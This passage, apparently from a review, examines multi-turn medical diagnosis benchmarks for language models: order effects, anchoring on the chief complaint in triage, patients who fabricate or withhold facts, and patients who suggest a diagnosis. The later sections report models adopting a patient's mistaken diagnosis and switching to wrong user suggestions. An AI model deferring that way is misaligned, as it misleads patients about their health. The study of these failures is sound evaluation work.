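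An ideal model would wait for the sufficiency point in every order and then give the same diagnosis. Across the nine models, between 29.0% and 52.9% of final outcomes changed with the order. An outcome counted as changed if the two orders led to different diagnoses, or if the model gave a diagnosis in only one of them.

Premature answers probably explain much of this. A model that answers on turn 3 of the fungus case has received only the man's age, his year-long hearing loss and his old ear operation. If the findings are shuffled, the first three might include the clay-like material that surgeons found in his middle ear, so the model would answer from different evidence even though the complete case is the same.

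Feng and colleagues therefore looked separately at pairs of runs in which the model waited until the sufficiency point both times. By then it had seen the same findings in both runs, and it gave the ten candidates nearly the same probabilities. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities on a scale from 0 to 0.69, was between 0.009 and 0.044. Yet 6.2% to 20.6% of these pairs ended differently, excluding Qwen3-8B, which had only seven such cases.

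Many of these remaining differences may be between answering and not answering. The nine models rank the same by how often their outcomes changed in these pairs as by how often they never answered in the original order. Qwen3-8B, which always answered, has the lowest rate of change, 3.6%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which most often didn't answer, has the highest, 20.6%. A model close to the threshold for answering could either answer or wait with almost the same probabilities for the diagnoses.

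### What an identical rerun would change

Some outcomes would change even if the order stayed the same, because of the randomness in the model's choice of words. Let p(y) be the probability that a model ends a case with outcome y in the original order, and q(y) the probability in the new order. The chance that two runs disagree is

R_p = 1 − Σ p(y)² for two runs in the original order,

R_q = 1 − Σ q(y)² for two runs in the new order,

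D = 1 − Σ p(y) q(y) for one run in each order.

The part of the disagreement that comes from the order is the excess over the average rerun rate:

D − (R_p + R_q)/2 = ½ Σ (p(y) − q(y))².

This is zero only if the two orders lead to the same probabilities.

Suppose a model diagnoses arteritis in 70% of runs and tension-type headache in the other 30%. Two runs of the same interview disagree 42% of the time. If a new order lowers the share of arteritis diagnoses to 40%, a run in the old order and a run in the new order disagree 54% of the time. The order accounts for only 9 points of that disagreement, because repeated runs in the same order would disagree 45% of the time on average across the two orders.

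Feng and colleagues don't report, alongside their order results, how often outcomes change when the same case is rerun unchanged, so the 29.0% to 52.9% may include some ordinary randomness. Their closest control was changing only the letters in front of the ten candidate diagnoses, which altered 9.7% to 28.8% of final outcomes. The largest of these figures is just below the smallest order effect, so every model changed its outcome more often when the findings were reordered than when the letters changed. The published ranges don't show how much more often for each model.

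A letter change measures sensitivity to something with no medical meaning, though it isn't a rerun because it alters the prompt. In another test, Feng and colleagues either repeated an earlier finding or added an irrelevant remark, such as one about sunny weather. The model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons.

Random variation between runs inflates a count of changed outcomes. It doesn't bias an average such as accuracy, because some changes raise the average and others lower it. Experiments that count changes therefore need a baseline from rerunning the same cases in the same order, while experiments that report averages mainly need enough cases.

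### Laboratory results that arrive early

Some findings seem to prompt a model to answer as soon as they appear. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* tested this with laboratory results in its MINT cases, where the model sees the question first and may revise its answer later. The researchers gave GPT-5 mini the same cases in ten turns, changing only whether the laboratory results came in turn 2, 5 or 10. The table shows how often the model gave its first answer in the same turn as the results.

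| Laboratory results arrive | All cases (%) | Diseases that depend on laboratory tests (%) | Other diseases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 2 | 75.0 | 88.0 | 45.5 |
| Turn 5 | 13.9 | 16.0 | 9.1 |
| Turn 10 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 9.1 |

The middle column covers fields such as hormone disorders, infections and blood cancers, and the last covers fields such as skin, nerve and childhood diseases.

The figures for turns 5 and 10 are low partly because the model had often answered already. In MINT's nine-turn cases, GPT-5 mini gave its first answer at turn 3.7 on average. The first row is clearer evidence, because three in four answers came on turn 2, much earlier than the model usually answers.

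The experiment also seems smaller than reported. The researchers describe 249 cases with laboratory findings, but no whole number of cases out of 249 gives 75.0%. All nine percentages fit a sample of 36 cases, with 25 in the middle column and 11 in the last. If that is the real sample, the 45.5% for other diseases represents five of 11 patients, so the effect for those diseases is uncertain.

Seeing test results early in the interview led the model to answer early most often for diseases that depend on laboratory tests, but it reduced accuracy more for other diseases. A blood test often settles the diagnosis of an infection or a hormone disorder, so answering on it reduces accuracy relatively little. The diagnosis of a skin or nerve disease usually depends on other evidence, and the researchers found substantially higher error rates for these diseases when the model answered early. They report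 that placing the results late prevents accuracy drops of up to 23.3%.

When test results came early in interviews about diseases whose diagnosis depends on them, GPT-5 mini made 77.8% of its corrections from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in the turn after the wrong answer.

### The chief complaint in emergency triage

A patient encounter starts with the chief complaint, which might affect how a model interprets everything after it. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined this in emergency triage, where a nurse questions arriving patients and sorts them by urgency. The model had to assign a level on the Emergency Severity Index, from 1 for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment to 5 for those who need no tests or treatments that count as hospital resources. The level depends on more than the complaint. For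 example, a heart rate above 100 can move an adult from level 3 to level 2.

The researchers used 425 conversations that language models had generated from real emergency records, and 50 that two experienced emergency clinicians had written. Six models read each conversation at five checkpoints. The first came after four turns, which contained the chief complaint, and the others after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining turns. The models didn't ask any questions, so the study tests how they use evidence someone else has gathered. For comparison, the models also rated the full written record.

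Srirag and colleagues measured agreement with the true level by *quadratic weighted kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights each error by the square of its distance from the true level. The table gives the results for the generated conversations. The last column is for a sample of 50, where the model or clinician could choose the checkpoint at which to assign the level.

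| Rater | Full record | First four turns | Whole conversation | Own choice of checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.215 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.195 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.295 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.009 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.016 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.280 |
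| Three clinicians | – | – | – | 0.887, 0.929, 0.943 |

Every model agreed much less with the true level after reading the whole conversation than after reading the record. Two models got reliably worse after the first four turns, and the other four didn't change by more than chance could explain. The models did better on the clinician-written conversations, scoring 0.48 to 0.63 at the end, but again none improved reliably after the first four turns.

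The clinicians' near-perfect scores show that the conversations contained enough information to choose the right urgency level. The clinicians were two doctors and a nurse with between three months and two years of emergency work. They usually waited for later turns before choosing a level, while most models chose after 25% or 50% of the remaining conversation. The clinicians co-authored the study but did not see the true levels or the models' answers. Their scores may also mean that urgency is clearer in generated conversations than in real patients. Even so, the best model reached only 0.295 on the same 50 conversations.

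To find out which turns the models relied on, Srirag and colleagues altered the generated conversations in several ways.

- **Shuffling the turns** lowered agreement at the first checkpoint by 0.09 to 0.25. By the end of the conversation, the differences were between −0.03 and +0.02, and none was statistically reliable.
- **Removing the chief complaint** lowered agreement by 0.03 to 0.21 at the first checkpoint. At the end, the loss was at most 0.09, and it was reliable for only three models.
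- **Moving the chief complaint to the end** had the same effect as removing it until the complaint appeared. Agreement then returned to about its original level in every model.
- **Removing blocks of later turns** made almost no difference.

The results of Srirag and colleagues suggest that the content of the chief complaint matters more than its position, which is a narrower claim than their conclusion that the models anchor on it. At the first checkpoint, shuffling replaces the complaint with other turns, so the model has different evidence as well as a different order. Once it has the whole conversation, neither shuffling nor delaying the complaint reliably changes agreement. The rest of the conversation can partly replace even the complaint's content, since the models did nearly as well without the four complaint turns as with them.

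The agreement score might not reflect some order effects. If a shuffle turned ten correct levels into wrong ones and ten wrong levels into correct ones, the score would barely change. MedEVM's count of changed outcomes would include all twenty, along with any random changes. Random changes are a smaller concern in the triage test because the models always chose their most likely next word.

The models did take in some information from the later turns. When given only the turns after the complaint, they could write a complaint close in meaning to the real one. In these turns, Claude and GPT-5.5 also agreed on an average of 3.8 warning signs per case for the most urgent generated patients and 1.8 for the least urgent.

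The models did not turn these facts into better ratings. Srirag and colleagues tracked the *surprisal* of the true level, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that level. Surprisal rises as the model considers the true level less likely. In the four open models, it rose at every checkpoint, by between 0.74 and 1.82 in total. For Qwen-3.5-9B, it rose from 2.22 to 2.96, meaning the typical probability fell from about 11% to 5%. Guessing evenly among the five levels would give 20%. Since agreement stayed roughly flat, the models were probably becoming more confident in the wrong levels they had already chosen. One of the four models improved on this measure in the clinician-written conversations.

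The models also made similar mistakes. They mostly answered 2 or 3 and rated the most urgent patients as less urgent than they were. They agreed with one another far more (about 0.7 on average) than with the true levels.

### When the opening steers the questions

In the triage test, a model that fixed on the opening complaint still received all the later facts, but in an interview it might never ask for them. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated patients who have up to four diseases at once. If one disease causes the opening complaint, the model will find the others only if it looks beyond that complaint.

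The doctor model could ask up to 20 questions. It was given a list of possible diseases and told that several might be present and that it should not stop after finding one. Six models interviewed 800 patients from each of two sources, and none found exactly the right set of diseases in more than 10% of interviews.

That result may not be due to the opening, since one disease may be harder to find. Kesmen and colleagues therefore created 195 simulated patients, each with two equally severe diseases, and ran each interview twice. The patient opened with symptoms of one disease the first time and the other the second time, while the rest of the record stayed the same. GPT-5.6 found the disease whose symptoms opened the interview 65% of the time and the other disease 32% of the time. Its most common answer, given in 47% of interviews, was the opening disease alone, and it named both in only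 17%. The smaller Gemma-4 found the opening disease 58% of the time and the other 41% of the time.

Each disease took both roles, so neither its difficulty nor random variation between runs can explain the average gap. The experiment is therefore the clearest evidence of an order effect among the four studies, although none of them compared its effects with a baseline of identical reruns. Kesmen and colleagues did check a related result for chance. Questions asked after the point where a model would have stopped seemed to reveal more true diseases, but wrong diseases with similar symptoms appeared almost as often.

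In the ordinary interviews, the patient opened with a single complaint. Kesmen and colleagues looked at 216 interviews by four open models in which a second disease was as severe as the one behind the opening complaint. After every turn, the same model, in a fresh call, read only the questions and answers so far and listed the diseases they supported. The disease behind the opening complaint first appeared on the list after a median of four questions, and the second disease after eleven. In 46% of the interviews, the doctor model stopped before the second disease appeared.

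The opening disease never appeared in 31% of interviews, compared with 46% for the other disease, so not coming first adds about 15 points. The models stopped after a median of twelve questions in these runs. They asked 17 to 20 with a slightly different prompt that showed the question count after each answer, so the 46% might be lower with that prompt. When Kesmen and colleagues forced the models to continue to 20 questions, the gap between the two diseases remained.

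Since the fresh reader knew nothing of the doctor model's hypotheses, the widening gap suggests that the model's questions followed the opening disease. An experiment by Kesmen and colleagues supports this. They paired patients who had two respiratory diseases with patients who had only one of them but the same opening complaint. They then compared GPT-5.6 with a decision tree trained on similar patients to pick the most informative question from the same menu. The tree changed its questions more than GPT-5.6 did when a second disease changed the answers. GPT-5.6 asked 21% of the tree's questions for patients with one disease and 12% for patients with two.

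The patient's opening complaint can also help the model find a second disease. When the complaint came with two symptoms that both diseases share, GPT-5.6 found the second disease in 51% of interviews, compared with 37% when those symptoms belonged to the first disease alone. But the share of interviews in which it named both diseases rose only from 27% to 32%, which could be chance. Often the model named the second disease instead of the first.

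CLIMB's patients are artificial combinations of records, and some pairs, such as laryngitis and bronchitis, would be hard to separate in a clinic. Most of the controlled results come from GPT-5.6 with its reasoning mode off. These experiments did not test how strongly an opening steers the interview when a patient has only one disease, as in most of the other benchmarks. The failed headache interview, which never got to the jaw, suggests that the opening could lead a model to miss relevant symptoms in such patients.

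### What reduces these effects

If early laboratory results trigger hasty answers, a system could hold them back until the model has taken a history. MINT tested the placement of results, but with fixed findings rather than in an interview. Holding results back would be dangerous when one calls for immediate treatment, so a doctor or separate program would still need to see results as soon as they arrive.

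Another option is to give a model the finished set of findings in several random orders and take the most common diagnosis. None of the four studies tested this. Srirag and colleagues took a majority vote over five answers to the same triage conversation, but this didn't raise the plateau, and neither did reasoning mode or instructions to plan first. A vote across the six models brought no lasting improvement either, as expected when models make the same mistakes.

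Averaging over orders should make a diagnosis more stable, but not always more accurate. With two possible diagnoses and five independent orders, a majority vote would be right 68% of the time if the model is right in 60% of orders, but only 32% of the time if it is right in 40%.

Having a model reread the interview seems to change its accuracy little in either direction. A fresh reading should help if the model had the facts but had fixed on an early idea. Kesmen and colleagues gave a new copy of GPT-5.6 a clean list of the questions and answers from the model's earlier interviews. The share of exactly correct diagnoses fell slightly, from 35.7% to 32.7% for patients with one disease and from 17.3% to 13.7% for those with two. In CRAFT-MD, by contrast, rewriting the conversation as a paragraph helped GPT-4 slightly.

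The largest tested improvement is in MedEVM. Reordering changed 28.5% to 44.5% of diagnoses when five models worked alone, and 0.9% to 4.5% when the same models used the procedure that retrieves reference pages and reviews each proposed diagnosis. Feng and colleagues didn't test which part of the procedure made the diagnoses less sensitive to order.

None of this recovers a fact that the model never asked for. When Kesmen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 the answers to the decision tree's questions instead of the answers to its own, the share it diagnosed exactly right rose from 32.7% to 47.0% among patients with one disease and from 13.7% to 23.2% among those with two. The tree itself got 81.5% of the two-disease patients exactly right, though it was trained on patients from the same generator. Even with the complete record, GPT-5.6 identified exactly the right two diseases in only 26.2% of cases,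 so better questions would solve only part of the problem for these patients.

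## Answers that are false, withheld or never checked

In most experiments so far, the simulated patients told the truth. Real patients sometimes misremember, guess, leave out embarrassing facts or make things up. A doctor model receives only the patient's report of a symptom, which may be wrong.

The earlier example of diseases A and B ignored false answers. A "yes" to a symptom that occurs in 80% of people with A and 10% of people with B raised the probability of A from 30% to 77%. Suppose instead that 20% of patients without the symptom say "yes" and 10% of those with it say "no". Of 1,000 patients, 300 have A, and 228 of them say yes: 216 of the 240 with the symptom and 12 of the 60 without it. The other 700 have B, and 189 of them say yes: 63 of the 70 with the symptom and 126 of the 630 without it. So 417 patients say yes and 228 of them have A, which makes the probability of A 55% instead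 of 77%. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 2.8.

In general, let a and b be the shares of people with A and B who have the symptom. Let f be the share of patients without the symptom who say yes, and w the share of patients with it who say no. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is

[a(1 − w) + (1 − a)f] / [b(1 − w) + (1 − b)f].

If nobody gives a false "yes" (f = 0), the term 1 − w cancels and the ratio is a/b, or 8, however many patients hide the symptom. If f is 20% and nobody hides it, the ratio is 3. False "yes" answers therefore cause nearly all of the drop in the ratio in this example, because 630 of the 700 people with B lack the symptom and any of them might claim it. The ratio also can't exceed 1/f, so when 20% of patients without a symptom claim to have it, a "yes" can't multiply the odds by more than 5, even if the symptom occurs only in A.

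A model that takes every answer as fact will be overconfident. After one "yes", it puts the probability of A at 77% when it should be 55%. After a "yes" to a second, independent symptom with the same frequencies, it puts A at 96% when it should be 77%. Two doubtful answers give about as much evidence as one reliable answer, so a careful interviewer needs roughly twice as many answers, but most benchmarks limit the number of turns.

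### Patients who invent, hide or garble facts

In *MedDialBench*, Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026) measured how different kinds of bad answers affect diagnosis. They used 85 of the 107 OSCE cases that Schmidgall and colleagues had compiled for AgentClinic and broke each into 8 to 16 facts that a patient could report. Claude Opus 4.5 played the patient. For each case, a language model wrote instructions for each kind of behavior, such as which facts to hide or which symptoms to invent. The doctor model had up to 20 turns before giving a diagnosis, with no examinations or laboratory tests.

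Each patient had 17 versions, of which one was cooperative, ten had a single bad behavior, and six combined two. Five doctor models each interviewed every version of every patient, for a total of 7,225 interviews. A judge model checked 100 of these and found that the patient showed every assigned behavior in 94.3% of the interviews that called for one, and never showed an unassigned one.

The table shows the average accuracy of the five models for each single behavior.

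| Patient's behavior | Average accuracy (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Invents symptoms or facts | 56.5 | 22.4 |
| Denies findings completely | 68.5 | 10.3 |
| Withholds facts | 68.9 | 9.9 |
| Dominates the conversation | 70.6 | 8.2 |
| Is impatient | 72.2 | 6.6 |
| Partly misunderstands the illness | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| Occasionally contradicts earlier answers | 75.8 | 3.1 |
| Is reluctant to disclose facts | 76.0 | 2.8 |
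| Cooperates fully | 78.8 | – |
| Speaks vaguely | 79.5 | −0.7 |
| Speaks incoherently | 81.2 | −2.4 |

A *fabricated answer* reports something that isn't true of the case, and a *withheld answer* is a true and relevant fact that the patient does not disclose when asked. Fabricated answers lowered each model's score by 18.8 to 30.6 points, and withheld answers lowered it by 5.9 to 14.1. Fabrication was the only behavior with a statistically significant effect on all five models. It also narrowed the gap between the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score with cooperative patients, 90.6%, but fell to 60.0% when patients fabricated answers, behind GPT-5.4 at 63.5%.

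The models still obtained most of the true facts from patients who made things up. Coverage fell by only 6 percentage points on average, compared with about 8 points for patients who withheld facts. The extra errors therefore came mostly from the false information.

Two of the cases show the difference. A patient with hemophilia, an inherited disorder that makes blood clot poorly, hid his bruising, swollen joints and family history. The models diagnosed bleeding after a tooth extraction, a sensible reading of what he had told them. The other patient had neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs that causes fever, rigid muscles and confusion. This patient denied some findings and invented a pounding headache and a sore neck, which together with the fever suggest meningitis. Four of the five models diagnosed meningitis. The fifth, Claude Opus 4.6, asked about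 medication, learned that the patient was taking the antipsychotic haloperidol, and made the correct diagnosis.

### When false and withheld answers combine

A patient can do both. Luo and colleagues used a ratio to test whether two behaviors together do more damage than their separate effects would predict:

O/E = (accuracy with both × accuracy with neither) / (accuracy with the first × accuracy with the second).

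Fabrication alone lowered average accuracy from 78.8% to 56.5%, or 72% of its original level. Withholding alone lowered it to 68.9%, or 87% of the original. If the two effects were independent, accuracy with both would be 78.8 × 0.72 × 0.87, or about 49.4%. Actual accuracy was 40.2%, which is 0.81 times that figure, so the combination was worse than expected.

The three pairs of behaviors that included fabrication had average ratios of 0.70 to 0.81. The three pairs without it had ratios of 0.97 to 1.09, even when they included denial. Luo and colleagues suggest that a patient who invents things fills the gaps in the history with a coherent false story, whereas denial only leaves gaps.

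In one case, a 59-year-old man had a harmless form of vertigo triggered by changes in head position. The fabricating version of the patient said his three-minute attack had lasted 10 or 15 minutes. The withholding version at first didn't mention that the attack was brief or that moving his head had set it off. All five models diagnosed each version correctly. When the patient both fabricated and withheld, four models diagnosed a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. Qwen 3.5 Plus still got it right because it asked whether the attack had started just after he moved his head, for example by rolling over in bed.

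The ratio probably understates how much the two behaviors compound each other. Hard cases tend to go wrong under either behavior alone, which should push the ratio above 1. This may be why patients who withheld facts and also dominated the conversation produced a ratio of 1.09. The ratio also varies a lot between models. For fabrication with withholding, the published accuracies give a ratio of 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6 but 1.04 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini did no worse than its losses from each behavior alone would predict.

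### How far to trust the comparison

Luo and colleagues kept a case only if at least one of the five models had diagnosed the cooperative patient correctly. This removed 22 of the 107 cases and raised the baseline accuracy. If those 22 cases count as failures for every model, average accuracy with cooperative patients is about 63% instead of 79%.

Selecting cases this way can also exaggerate the losses, because a model may have solved some cases by luck and would then score lower in a second interview with the same cooperative patient. If this effect were large, models would score below the baseline with every other version of the patient. They scored slightly above it with the vague and incoherent patients, so the filter probably affects the level of the scores much more than the losses.

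It is less certain that better questioning can recover withheld facts. With cooperative patients, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 used 17 to 18 turns, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 9 to 11. When patients withheld facts and dominated the conversation, coverage fell by 11.7 to 14.1 points for the two models that asked more and by 16.4 to 17.9 points for the two that asked less. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 12 points for the models that asked more and 14 to 17 for those that asked less. But Qwen 3.5 Plus, which used about 12 turns, lost the least accuracy, 5.9 points. The number of questions was not controlled, and the models differ in many other ways, so the smaller losses may not be due to asking more questions.

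The instructions to the simulated patient also make withheld facts recoverable. In the vertigo case, the patient reveals a hidden fact once the doctor model asks about it directly, explains why it matters and offers reassurance, but has no instruction to take back an invented headache. Part of the difference between withholding and fabrication therefore comes from how Luo and colleagues defined the two behaviors, although real patients may behave this way too.

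How much harm each behavior does in practice also depends on how common it is. Luo and colleagues cite research in which 60 to 81% of patients reported having withheld relevant information from a clinician. They put the share of clinical assessments with exaggerated or invented symptoms at 15 to 50%, depending on the context. Few of those patients would fabricate as thoroughly as the simulated ones, so withholding could cause as many wrong diagnoses overall as fabrication, despite its smaller effect in the benchmark.

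### Does unclear speech matter?

Vague and incoherent patients did not harm diagnosis in MedDialBench. Another study from April 2026, *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues), seems to contradict this. It gave 300 simulated patients realistic difficulties in communicating, and seven open-weight models lost 15.3 to 24.5 points of accuracy.

They distinguish six kinds of "noise": poor memory, limited knowledge of medical terms, strong emotion, a rambling style, reluctance to talk about stigmatized behavior, and fixed ideas from reading about symptoms online. Each patient had two of these at mild to fairly severe levels. In one example, a 45-year-old woman is having a heart attack. When she describes her symptoms clearly, the doctor model diagnoses it in six turns. When she is unsure of dates and uses everyday words, the model gets the diagnosis wrong after 14 turns.

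| Doctor model | Clear patients (%) | Noisy patients (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.5 | 69.2 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.1 | 65.5 | 16.6 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 79.2 | 63.1 | 16.1 |
| Meditron-70B | 78.4 | 62.8 | 15.6 |
| BioMistral-7B | 64.2 | 41.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8 | 40.2 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.0 | 33.5 | 24.5 |

The interviews also became 34 to 55% longer. Training on medical text didn't help, since the three medical models (OpenBioLLM, Meditron and BioMistral) lost about as much as general models of the same size.

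A simulated patient told to act confused may invent symptoms, and the experiment would then measure fabrication instead of unclear speech. VeriSim therefore checks each reply before the doctor model sees it. One call to a language model splits the reply into separate medical claims. The program looks up each claim in an index of about 100,000 medical terms, where it has tagged those that apply to this patient. A second call compares the claims with these entries and with the patient's record. "I take my blood pressure pill" passes if the patient takes such a drug, while "I take my diabetes pill" fails if the record has no diabetes drug. If a claim fails, the patient has to answer again. The checker also rejects false denials, unless the patient's assigned noise explains them.

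Without controls, the simulated patient invented symptoms in 24.2% of its responses. A prompt telling the model to verify its replies lowered this to 17.8%, and the full checker lowered it to 6.7%. Invented symptoms can therefore enter a benchmark by accident, and Luo and colleagues' results suggest that they would make the doctor model perform much worse.

The difference between the two studies has at least two plausible explanations. One is that unclear speech in MedDialBench left the amount of information intact. Incoherent patients gave long answers, and the models learned slightly more facts from them than from clear patients. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why unclear speech did no harm in their test. Another is that some of VeriSim's noise would count as false or withheld answers in MedDialBench. Reluctant patients withhold facts, and forgetful ones turn "three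 days ago, Tuesday morning" into "maybe last week", which the checker allows. Mansouri and colleagues say that deliberate withholding contributes to the loss.

The other explanation is that VeriSim tested older and weaker models. Of the failures that Mansouri and colleagues analyzed, 43.6% came from the model following a tangent. A patient with pneumonia who talks about a family trip, for example, may lead the model to look for infections that travelers catch. In another 38.2%, the model didn't clarify an everyday expression such as "sugar problems", which here meant type 2 diabetes. The newest models may make these mistakes less often. Both explanations could be true, and running the five models from MedDialBench on only VeriSim's rambling patients would help tell them apart.

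An earlier experiment somewhat supports the second explanation. In *The Dialogue That Heals*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) added behaviors to their simulated patients one layer at a time, with GPT-4o-Mini as the doctor model.

| Patient | Accuracy (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 57.6 | 51.3 |
| Also reveals at most three facts per turn | 56.8 | 43.8 |
| Also uses vague, everyday language | 52.0 | 39.7 |
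| Also forgets, misunderstands and reacts emotionally | 51.4 | 39.5 |

The limit on facts per turn caused the largest fall in coverage but lowered accuracy by less than one point. Everyday language lowered accuracy by 4.8 points and coverage by only 4.1, so this small model probably had trouble interpreting what patients said, as well as getting them to say it. Gong and colleagues always added the behaviors in the same order, so their figures don't show what each would do alone. Emotional reactions and poor memory might have lowered accuracy more if they had been added first.

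### True findings that point the wrong way

An answer can mislead without being false. In the fungus case from MedEVM, a flat result on a test of eardrum movement suggests fluid behind the eardrum, a much more common problem than a ball of fungus. The patient could have both, so the result doesn't rule out the fungus, and the fungal threads seen under the microscope still settle the diagnosis.

Feng and colleagues inserted misleading findings into 318 cases. For each case they picked one of the wrong candidate diagnoses and wrote two findings that supported it, one weakly and one strongly. Three language models had to agree that the original decisive finding still determined the correct diagnosis. A sound reasoner would therefore still reach that diagnosis, but might not if a patient invented a complete picture of meningitis.

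When the finding came early, accuracy was 1.0 to 26.7 percentage points lower with the strong version than with the weak one. Qwen3-8B lost the least, but its accuracy was already low with the weak version. The other eight models were 21.7 to 35.0 points more likely to give the wrong diagnosis that the finding supported when they saw the strong version.

Even after seeing all the evidence, including the decisive finding, the nine models gave the wrong diagnosis 4.4 to 12.5 points more probability if the early misleading finding had been strong rather than weak. When the misleading finding came after the evidence was already sufficient, the models ranked the correct diagnosis first 3.9 to 17.9 points less often with a strong finding than with a weak one. The loss compared with no misleading evidence at all is probably larger.

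### When the patient suggests a diagnosis

Patients often offer their own diagnosis, such as "I think it's just a migraine." This is a conclusion the patient has drawn from symptoms that the model should ask about anyway, so treating it as a separate finding counts those symptoms twice. The guess may add a little information, for instance if the patient has had migraines before, and the model can ask about that too.

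*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) measured how much a patient's wrong guess affects the doctor model's answer. The researchers turned 1,273 licensing exam questions from MedQA into conversations, with GPT-4o-Mini playing the patient. In the standard version, the patient gave a full and accurate account. In the biased version, the patient believed one of the wrong answer options, emphasized whatever fitted it and played down the rest, without inventing or omitting any facts. After three rounds, the doctor model picked one of four options.

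All six models did worse with the biased patient. The table also shows results for the most successful of three prompt changes, which told the model to consider all relevant medical aspects. It also shows results when a separate reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-mini, made the final diagnosis from the transcript.

| Doctor model | Accurate patient (%) | Biased patient (%) | Biased, told to consider everything (%) | Biased, o1-mini diagnoses (%) |
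|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 54.0 | 67.3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 | 29.6 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 39.8 | 65.8 |

The losses range from 7.0 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 39.0 for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's score of 25% matches random guessing, but the model wasn't guessing. It agreed with the patient's mistaken diagnosis in 81% of its errors, or about 61% of all conversations. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 46.7% of its errors.

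Zuo and colleagues compare these shares with one third, the share expected if errors fell evenly on the three wrong options. That baseline is too low, because they deliberately gave the patient the most plausible wrong option, which models would choose in more than a third of their errors even with an unbiased patient. The share of errors that fall on the same option in the standard conversations would be a better baseline. The accuracy losses don't depend on the baseline.

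None of the changes to the prompt solved the problem. Telling the models to consider everything raised accuracy for all six, by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Telling them to look for bias in the patient's statements changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +7.8 points, and telling them to separate objective from subjective information changed it by between −7.0 and +2.5 points. Reducing the randomness of the models' word choice didn't help, and it lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's accuracy by a further 13.3 points.

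Handing the transcript to o1-mini raised accuracy for five of the six models, by 9.7 to 38.7 points. Zuo and colleagues calculate that this recovered about 90 to 140% of the loss for those five, but o1-mini is also the better diagnostician and raised accuracy with unbiased patients too. Comparing o1-mini's results on the two kinds of transcript isolates the effect of the bias, and shows that the patient's wrong belief still lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 14.8 points. For GPT-4o, the loss grew from 8.5 to 12.4 points.

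When o1-mini conducted the conversations itself, the biased patient lowered its accuracy by only 2.1 points, from 87.2% to 85.1%. The bias therefore affected it more when it read another model's conversation. Those transcripts contain the first model's remarks as well as the patient's, and if that model agrees with the patient, the wrong diagnosis probably looks better supported.

These patients were unusually stubborn, holding the same belief from start to finish, and the wrong diagnosis always appeared among the answer options. A later study, *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), addresses the stubbornness by grading the strength of the patient's belief. The six models Zuo and colleagues tested are also old, and the best two lost much less than the others, so current models may resist such patients better.

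### Sticking with a diagnosis or switching

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade Diagnostic Reasoning* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, March 2026) tested 17 models, including a more recent model. Each model received a complete case and chose between two answers. In each later turn it received a new suggestion and could keep its answer or switch. This isolates the effect of suggestions, but it isn't an interview, since the model asks no questions.

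In the first version, the correct answer was one of the first two options and every later suggestion was wrong. A model with a fixed ranking of the options would score the same in this format as when it saw them all together, because it would prefer the correct answer to each rival in turn exactly when it would pick that answer from the full list. On difficult cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and its sister journals, 14 of the 17 models scored lower in this format. GPT-5.2 lost 2 points, GPT-4o 17 and Llama-3.1-70B 29. Three Qwen3 models lost more than 40.

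The models were even less likely to keep the correct answer when it was to reject every option. In this version, the researchers replaced the correct diagnosis with "None of the Above". GPT-5.2 then lost 30 points, GPT-4o 50 and Llama-3.1-70B 42. The average loss across all the models was 32 points, compared with 14 when the correct answer was a diagnosis. This matters for interviews, where "I don't know yet" is often the right response for many turns.

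A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly in both versions if its first answer was right, so Guo and colleagues also tested whether models could accept a correct suggestion. After a model had correctly rejected a wrong option, they offered it either the right diagnosis or another wrong one.

| Model | Switched to the right diagnosis (%) | Switched to a wrong one (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
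| GPT-5.2 | 93 | 20 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 53 | 1.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 88 | 47 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93 | 60 | 1.6 |

The last column works as a likelihood ratio. If the user is as likely to suggest the right diagnosis as a wrong one and GPT-5.2 switches to the suggestion, there is an 82% chance that the suggestion is right. For GPT-4o, the chance is 64%, so its agreement is only weak evidence that the suggestion is right. Several smaller models switched to wrong suggestions about as often as to right ones, so their agreement provides no such evidence.

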